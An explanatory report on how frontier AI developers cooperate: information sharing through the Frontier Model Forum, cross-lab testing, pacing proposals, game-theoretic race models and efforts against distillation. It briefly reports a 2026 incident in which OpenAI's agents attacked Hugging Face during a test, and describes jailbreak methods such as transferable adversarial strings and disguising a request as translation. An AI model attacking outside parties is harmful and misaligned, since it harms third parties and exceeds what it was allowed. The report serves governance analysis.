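# How frontier AI developers cooperate and are held to it: shared testing, information sharing and coordination norms

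## Who deals with whom, and what governance can change

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most existing and proposed rules apply to each company separately, requiring it to test and secure its model and to tell an authority when something goes wrong. But the companies also deal with each other, and with governments and outside researchers. They pass on warnings about attacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Since the summer of 2026, several industry leaders have publicly discussed slowing down together.

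Interaction governance means the rules, agreements and institutions that shape these dealings, not the conduct of any single company. Its basic unit is the channel, a regular route by which information, model access or a commitment passes from one party to another.

### The parties and their channels

Developers hold most of what others want to see, including the models, internal test results, and logs of how people misuse their products. One way they can share information with each other is through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that the industry set up in 2023 and funds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of US competition law, lists the FMF's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on that list, so a warning shared only among members won't reach some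 companies that may need it.

Governments test frontier models and enforce rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine the models and report their findings, but they are not regulators and cannot impose duties or penalties. The European Commission can impose both on developers of the largest models under the EU AI Act, and competition authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission can act against an agreement between rivals that restrains trade.

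Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, work with a developer's consent and sometimes inside its offices. Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access are called embedded evaluators. Academic researchers, who want to publish, usually have less access, much the same as a paying customer's.

The channels differ in timing and direction. Information sharing can happen before anything has gone wrong, as when a developer briefs an agency on a new capability or on early findings from its own attempts to break a model (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Incident reporting comes afterwards, within a set period, and typically runs one way, from industry to an authority. Incident response, in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, happens in real time and runs in several directions, because the people containing the damage need answers from each other. The fears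 in the last column of the table are inferences from what each party has at stake.

| Channel | What passes along it | Who can close it | What each side fears losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and developer: warnings | Flaws in models, signs of attackers, dangerous capabilities | Any company, by keeping quiet | Sender: secrets and reputation. Receiver: the excuse of not having known |
| Developer and developer: cross-lab evaluation (one company tests a rival's model, with consent) | Model access one way, test results the other | Either company | Tested company: know-how and good name. Tester: its private test methods |
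| Developer and developer: agreement to pause or slow down | Promises, and evidence that each company keeps them | Any party, by leaving; a competition authority, by going to court | Each company: its place in the race, if the others cheat |
| Developer and government testing institute | Model access and briefings one way, findings the other | Either side, where access is voluntary | Developer: time before launch, and control over what regulators learn. Institute: its access |
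| Developer and regulator | Incident reports and required documents | The developer, unless a law compels it | Developer: money, through fines and lawsuits. Regulator: timely facts |
| Developer and affected party | Details of an attack or accident, and help with containing it | Either side | Developer: its legal position. Affected party: time |
| Developer and independent evaluator | Access to staff, systems and training records one way, findings the other | The developer, unless a contract or law prevents it | Developer: confidentiality. Evaluator: independence, and the next invitation |
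| Developer and academic researcher | Model access one way, reports of flaws and published papers the other | The developer, by shutting the account | Developer: time to fix a flaw before the world reads about it. Researcher: access, and freedom to publish |

A developer can close nearly all of these channels on its own, and several of them without anyone noticing. For example, if a company sends no warnings, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped sharing them or has found nothing to warn about.

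### A duty to test, and a way to pass the result on

Direct regulation places legal duties on each developer separately, and a public authority enforces them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The authority can judge whether a company has done its testing without knowing anything about that company's rivals.

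Suppose a company's testing finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and the company repairs its own model. It has met its duty to test, but the same jailbreak may work on four other companies' models, and the duty to test does not require it to warn them. Sharing the warning takes a separate arrangement, with someone to send it to, a shared understanding of which findings deserve one, and some assurance that the recipient will not exploit it commercially.

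Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement of this kind in March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* names three categories of information it covers: vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as the identity or methods of an attacker; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to operate autonomously. The agreement is voluntary, and as Felstead notes, the public knows very little about how the sharing works in practice. The FMF's description establishes that a channel exists, but not how much information members share through it.

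The two approaches overlap. Felstead credits colleagues with the observation that the Article 55 duties are a "forcing function" for collaboration, since they raise the minimum standard for every company in a coordinated way. If all companies have to test, none falls behind the others by doing so. A law can also create a channel for sharing information, for example by requiring companies to report incidents. It is therefore useful to ask whether a measure addresses a company's neglect of its own model or its lack of something that only another party can provide.

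Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave several reasons to doubt that regulation alone would be enough. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology. Companies can move to another country, so strict national rules may lead governments to compete on leniency. Rules that react to events may also come too late for a fast-moving technology. They observed that there was little AI-specific regulation at the time, which is no longer true in Europe. Their worry that neither companies nor regulators can measure how dangerous a system is remains more relevant. It applies to voluntary arrangements too, because companies cannot share a warning about a danger that none of them has detected.

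Interaction governance can change what a company knows about its rivals, what it expects them to do, and how soon it finds out if those expectations are wrong. It can also lower the legal risk of talking to them. It has much less effect on how much a company gains by being first.

### Why some risks cross company lines

Models from different companies resemble each other in design and training, so an attack developed on one can work on others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tuned odd-looking strings of text against small open models and found that the same strings also got past the safeguards of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though with very uneven success. An attacker who has broken one product therefore has a head start on the next, but other developers get no head start on defending against the attack unless someone tells them about it.

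A serious accident at one company can also bring regulation on all of them, or do enough damage to harm its rivals and their customers. It can reveal a weakness that the others share but haven't noticed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this last point about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it. A chief executive has reasons to spread the blame for a rival's accident, but stronger reasons not to implicate his own company, so the admission about Anthropic carries some weight.

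The third risk can arise without anyone making a mistake. Askell and colleagues describe it as a race in which several companies are building similar systems and each prefers a higher finishing place to a lower one. If one company moves some money from safety work to speed, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they have all done it, their expected places are roughly what they were at the start, but every system is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem, because each company would have preferred that all of them hold back, but none could bring that about alone.

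The argument applies to the real industry only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and safety work adds less to speed than other uses of the same money would. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no advantage to being first. Some of the research they cite finds that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader. Other industries also reward speed without ending in disaster. Askell and colleagues give the example of pharmaceuticals, where they think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them.

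The best evidence that the pressure is real is testimony from people who work under it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their testimony doesn't measure the pressure, and they may want other companies to slow down with them. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *AI Pacing Agreements* that OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other work after the Hugging Face incident, without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. So a company can slow down alone, at least for a while after an incident, but it is unclear whether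 it would do so for a year without an accident to explain the delay to investors.

Competition can occasionally encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a coordination norm (a shared expectation about what developers do in a given situation) can spread without an agreement. However, he is describing his own company, and the practices involved were easy for rivals to copy. He does not claim that the effect removes the pressure to cut corners.

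### From a charter to open talk of slowing down

The idea that a developer might owe something to its rivals is older than the current AI industry. OpenAI adopted a charter in 2018, which The Next Web covered as new on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

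It was unusual for a company to promise to give up a race, but the promise barely amounts to an arrangement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter contains no test for which projects count as value-aligned, or for what "close" means, and concludes that the promise may never come into use. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions had been met. The rival would then have to accept the help, which would presumably mean opening its work to a competitor.

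OpenAI's charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by its chief executive, does not repeat the promise. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is vaguer about what OpenAI would do, but arguably more realistic, since it allows for several developers near the front at once and gives governments a role.

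In 2019, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, set out a theory of cooperation between AI developers. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, including trust, and four strategies for encouraging it, including joint research on safety problems and more outside oversight. Their most useful contribution to later debates was a narrow definition of cooperation. Under this definition, companies cooperate if they keep investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, even if they compete over everything else.

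Governments became involved in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Several concerned each company's own conduct, such as testing models before release, but the companies also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Within a week, four of the companies had announced the FMF. The FMF's information-sharing agreement followed in March 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint evaluation on models that were already public.

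Until the summer of 2026, the channels had carried information and model access. Discussion then turned to the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, according to a passage quoted in a Lawfare commentary. In late July, the employees' statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option would exist. This was less than some headlines suggested. OpenAI replied that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, Reuters reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

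Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes Sam Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

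Together, these statements sound stronger than they are. Anthropic's June offer depends on what others do and on someone being able to check. Altman agreed to a goal, which is much easier than agreeing to a limit. Embedded evaluators are the firmest proposal and, as Holland & Knight observes, the only one that needs no coordination between competitors. But a company's rivals benefit from its evaluator only if the evaluator may share its findings with them or a government.

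By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and had outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three are duties a regulator could enforce on a single company, but a company that obeys a speed limit while its rivals do not falls behind.

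## Working out who gains by breaking an agreement

Whether a company would break a speed limit that its rivals keep depends on what it would gain. When two companies can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs determine this. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for cooperating alone. R (reward) is what each company gets if both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect.

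The payoffs below are invented for illustration. In a real case, someone would have to estimate them for each company and each promise, because two companies can have good reasons to warn each other about hackers but no good reason to delay a product.

### Dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and P is larger than S. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the payoffs look like this (the company's own payoff comes first in each cell):

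| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival cooperates, a company gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the company gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting pays more either way, so both companies defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. With these payoffs, trust doesn't help, because a company gains 2 by defecting if it is certain its rival will cooperate, compared with 1 if it is certain its rival will defect.

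In an assurance game, R is larger than T, so a company does best when everyone cooperates, itself included. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0:

| Assurance game | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
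| Company defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither company gains here by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but each risks being the only one to keep it. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating brings 4p on average and defecting brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above two-thirds. Below that, defecting is the sensible choice even for a company that would much prefer mutual cooperation.

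Cooperation is harder with more companies. Suppose there are five, and a single defector leaves the cooperators with 0. Each company now needs at least a two-thirds chance that all four of the others will cooperate. If each cooperates independently with probability p, then p⁴ must be at least two-thirds, so p must be about 90%. In practice, companies watch each other and hear the same news, so their decisions would tend to be correlated, and somewhat less confidence in each would be enough.

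*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes public debate for mostly assuming that it is one. Some executives' statements do sound more like an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei said that he would prefer that as well. Such statements are weak evidence, though, because an executive who expects his competitors to keep going gives up nothing by saying that he would stop if everyone else did.

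In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology, and doing so exposes both to a disaster that would wipe out their profits. While the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. So companies that at first have an incentive to race can end up in an assurance game as their systems become more dangerous.

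The companies may disagree about when that point has come. If one company out of five thinks the danger is small, it will break the agreement regardless. The other four will break it too if they know this and their own restraint is worthless without the fifth.

### Repetition, and how long a breach stays hidden

Companies deal with the same rivals month after month, so they can punish a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation. In the harshest version, a company cooperates until the first breach and then defects for ever. Whether that threat deters a breach depends on the discount factor d, the value today of a point that arrives one period later. A d of 0.9 might mean that the company is impatient, or that the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending before the next period.

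In the dilemma above, cooperating forever brings 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A company that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

This assumes that the rival notices the breach after one period. If it takes k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. That requires d to be at least about 0.84 for k=4 and about 0.94 for k=12.

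The chance that someone will win the race outright matters far more than ordinary impatience, which is rarely the obstacle to cooperation. On these numbers, a company that discounts the future at 3% a year would still cooperate if a breach took twenty years to come to light. But if there is a 10% chance each month that someone wins, detection must come within six months to deter cheating. Raising the prize from T=5 to T=11 increases the required value of dᵏ from 0.5 to 0.8 and shortens that limit to two months.

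Cooperation is even harder to sustain when everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both companies defect. Their behavior in the round before then can't be rewarded or punished either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In AI, the decisive round might be a training run that gives one company a lead its rivals can never close. Companies don't know when that will happen, so cooperation needn't break down from the start, but each has more reason to cheat as the moment seems to approach. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once. An assurance game doesn't have this last-round problem, because keeping the agreement is still the best response to a rival that cooperates.

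Askell and colleagues note that repetition can also turn a dilemma into something like an assurance game. Suppose d is 0.8 and each company chooses between two policies: cooperate until the other side defects, or always defect. Two cooperators each get 15 over the whole future. A permanent defector gets 9 against a cooperator, who gets 4, and two permanent defectors get 5 each. Cooperating is then worth trying even if a company thinks there is only a one-in-seven chance that its rival will do the same. But if a breach goes unnoticed for four periods, the defector's total rises to almost 17, more than the 15 from cooperating, and the companies are back in a dilemma.

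Faster detection doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can't restart, so each would like to see its rival stop first. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms racing for ever is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. If it travels fast enough, they always stop eventually. But when each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop, somewhat faster news can at first destroy an agreement to stop together, because each firm loses less by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped.

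### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from the same comparison of expected payoffs, and each factor corresponds to one of the quantities above. The examples come from their discussion of openness, markets, regulation and liability.

| Factor | What it means | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will cooperate | Raises p | Companies are open about their plans and actions |
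| Shared upside | More to gain if everyone cooperates | Raises R | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by cooperating alone | Raises S | Customers reward a careful company even if its rivals are careless |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by defecting alone | Lowers T | Regulators fine a company that neglects safety |
| Shared downside | More to lose if everyone defects | Lowers P | Courts hold every careless company liable |

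In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of cooperation lowers the confidence a company needs in the other from two-thirds to one-half. With four other companies, the confidence it needs in each falls from about 90% to 84%. So protecting a company that cooperates alone can help as much as making cheating less profitable, and it may be easier to agree on.

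The factors affect each other. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to return the trust, and distrust spreads in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small lead is worth more when the leaders are nearly level, and each knows that this tempts the other to break the agreement. Increasing the shared downside is an awkward goal, since nobody should want mutual racing to end worse than it already would, but a designer can correct a company's belief that it would end well.

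Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is too simple. Real companies cooperate by degrees, may underinvest in safety without meaning to defect, and may disagree about whether someone has broken a promise. Permanent retaliation is dangerous in these conditions because one misunderstanding would end the arrangement, though they note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

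*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that companies should know how far along their rivals are, even if openness builds trust. In its model, each team has a capability somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

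A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, which depends only on their average chance of winning. Once capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is ahead by a full point can choose complete safety, but one that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because its rival could overtake it if it chose a higher one.

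This doesn't hold for all values. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public knowledge, compared with 78% when each team knows only its own. Complete ignorance is still the safest at 50%, but companies that compare their AI models every week can't return to it. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model.

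The teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, so information can give them a reason to cheat but can't help them catch a cheat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time, and in their model secrecy causes the harm. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. When the firms race, both go at full speed. When they pace, they keep level with the threshold, and a firm that is ahead usually lets the other catch up.

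Whether permanent pacing or permanent racing can last depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing is not an equilibrium when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

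With α=2, β=1 and g=½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced. A leader that slows down against a rival that never will gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down alone reduces its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing.

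They then let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival can respond. At low risk, pacing fails however short this delay is, and at high risk it holds however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, so they suggest embedded evaluators, who could reveal internal progress earlier.

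The two models suggest that a leader is tempted to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but is less likely to break an agreement if it knows a rival will soon detect the breach. An arrangement should therefore give companies prompt evidence that each of them is within its limit, and be more careful about sharing exact capability rankings. These two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because a company that reports its distance from a limit also reveals something about its position in the race.

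### How much the prize and the shared danger each contribute

A company may race because it wants to win, or because most of the danger it adds falls on others. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these two reasons in a November 2026 working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while 5% goes to safety and the rest to customers. The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to existing dangers.

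A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Someone wins the prize however fast the labs develop, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest. With three labs, each also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

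Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the required reduction is r, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. In the calibration, with three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

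The results for this case are below. The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

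The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if done first, but only 39% if the hazard externality has already been removed. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap and the externality 35%.

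Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share is then 69% if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second and 44% on average, so the externality becomes the larger part. Whether a designer should work on the prize or on liability for shared harm therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. In the 75% case, if only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised controls and audits in September 2026,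 would not slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose its speed.

The percentages deserve less confidence than the direction of the results. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and that choice largely explains why the contest matters so much in each lab's decision. The method doesn't work if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10%, although their questions weren't specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

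Gan states four limits:

- Labs keep the same research share throughout, their safety effort is fixed, and income from customers doesn't count.
- Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and the model leaves out how sharing discoveries at home interacts with access from abroad.
- Safety research doesn't speed up as total computing power grows.
- The inputs are illustrative targets, not estimates from data.

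The fixed research share matters most for anyone designing an agreement, because it means labs in Gan's model cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and their pacing sometimes lasts without any law. Gan's result that a pledge would not hold therefore applies to a pledge that labs cannot back with retaliation.

### How far each channel enforces itself

Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, so any ranking of the channels is an inference from what each company stands to gain. Sharing warnings about attackers is probably the closest to self-enforcing. Sending a warning takes some staff time and may embarrass the sender, but the sender will need warnings from others later. Suppose a company gets 3 per period when everyone shares and 3.2 when it stays silent while others share, and everyone gets 1 if sharing collapses. With a d of 0.84, a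 company could hide its silence for 13 periods and still be no better off than if it had shared. This tolerance is useful because silence is hard to detect. The incentive to share is weaker for a newly found dangerous capability, because rivals also learn from the warning what the sender's model can do.

When two AI companies test each other's models, each can see at once if the other refuses to take part, and can refuse in turn. This keeps both taking part as long as each learns something from the exchange, but it does much less to make them thorough. A tester can search half-heartedly, and the tested company can supply a model that no longer matters much to its business. A company with a long lead may also decide it has little to learn from its rival and leave without breaking any promise.

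Companies have little incentive of their own to keep an agreement to report incidents. The reporting company risks fines and lawsuits, most of the benefit goes to others, and rivals cannot retaliate against an omission they don't know about. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a serious AI accident, like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives companies a shared reason to prevent accidents, but it can also give them a reason to keep quiet about one. Unless an affected party is likely to discover the incident anyway, an outside body has to penalize companies for not reporting, which a public authority can do one company at a time.

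Pauses are the hardest agreements to classify. The gain from breaking one may be the largest of all, and it may be permanent. If companies think the danger is small, a pause is a dilemma that could be close to its last round, and promises alone won't sustain it. If they all think the danger is serious, it is an assurance game and can hold without penalties. But on the numbers above, each of five companies would have to be about 90% sure that each of the others would keep to the pause, which seems unlikely when they cannot observe their rivals' training runs.

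## Sharing threat and vulnerability information between developers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took a year to prepare its March 2025 information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF worked with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could tell each other.

### What the members may tell each other

These invented examples show what a recipient could do with each of the agreement's three categories of information.

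| Category | Example | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak that disguises a forbidden request as a translation exercise | Try it on its own models and repair them |
| Threats | Payment details and internet addresses that one attacker used to open 300 accounts | Search its own records for the same customer |
| Capabilities of concern | Tests in which a new model broke into a well-defended network without human help | Test its own next model for the same ability |

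Vulnerabilities and threats both involve somebody attacking a model, but a capability of concern can appear in a model that is working as its developer intended. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives a reason to share information about these capabilities too: a developer may revise its own safety levels or scaling policy when it learns what another company's model can do.

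Only member companies of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it planned trials with other frontier developers, and in May it still described expansion as a future step. The information must concern a large-scale risk to national security or public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce profanity presumably doesn't qualify.

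Recipients may use shared information only for specified purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and repairing the recipient's own systems. Another lets a company generate training data from the shared material, but only to close known safety gaps.

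The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says that by February 2026 its members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF has also used this information to write guidance and build test datasets on "dual-use" prompts, which are biology or computer security requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Before the agreement, it had already alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on misuse.

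Non-members can check little of this because the text of the agreement isn't public. The FMF's published accounts don't give the number of reports, a breakdown by company, the typical time from a report to a fix, or any penalty for misusing a rival's information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of implementation and use "unclear", and the two updates since then have not clarified them. The FMF claims that the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but the companies it is describing also fund it. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but yearly totals and a median repair time would reveal very little and would at least show whether anyone uses the channel.

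### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the channel concerns copying by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions of their products. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it without permission, usually in breach of the developer's terms of service.

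*Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how an outsider can copy a model by using its replies as training data. The outsider might ask the model to reason through difficult problems step by step, criticize reasoning that another model has drafted, or grade answers and explain the grades. The copying is hard to detect because honest customers make all of these requests too.

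On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) first reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three rivals were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxies" to extract American companies' work (Defense One, 2026). An operation spread across so many proxies may look like ordinary traffic to each company. Pooling information makes sense because the same prompts or payment details appearing at three companies are less likely to be a coincidence.

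The government quickly sided with the companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would authorize sanctions on those responsible for distillation, and the White House issued a memorandum the next day. In it, the administration promised to share more intelligence on large-scale distillation with companies and to help them coordinate against it.

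OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are fierce competitors, but they have a shared interest in stopping other developers from training models on their outputs. If a Chinese developer trains a model on OpenAI's outputs, that model also competes with Anthropic and Google, so each of the three gains when another blocks an attempt. The details they exchange, such as suspicious accounts, reveal little about how their own models work. A jailbreak warning, by contrast, mostly spares a rival some harm. The sender may gain a safer industry and perhaps a useful warning in return, but these benefits are less certain than the benefit of keeping a competitor from catching up.

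The FMF presents distillation as a safety problem because a copy can pick up a model's abilities without its safeguards. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee by the head of the FMF, adds that anyone can misuse such a copy once a developer releases it openly. The argument has merit, but it also suits the companies very well. Fortune (2026) noted that American developers want tough action against foreign copying while they defend their own mass collection of data as fair use.

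So the distillation work is weak evidence of how the same companies behave when a warning would help only a rival. Commercial threats also may not motivate them more than other threats do. The FMF reported jailbreak sharing seven weeks before Bloomberg's story, and nobody has published figures for either kind of sharing.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to a second company's fix

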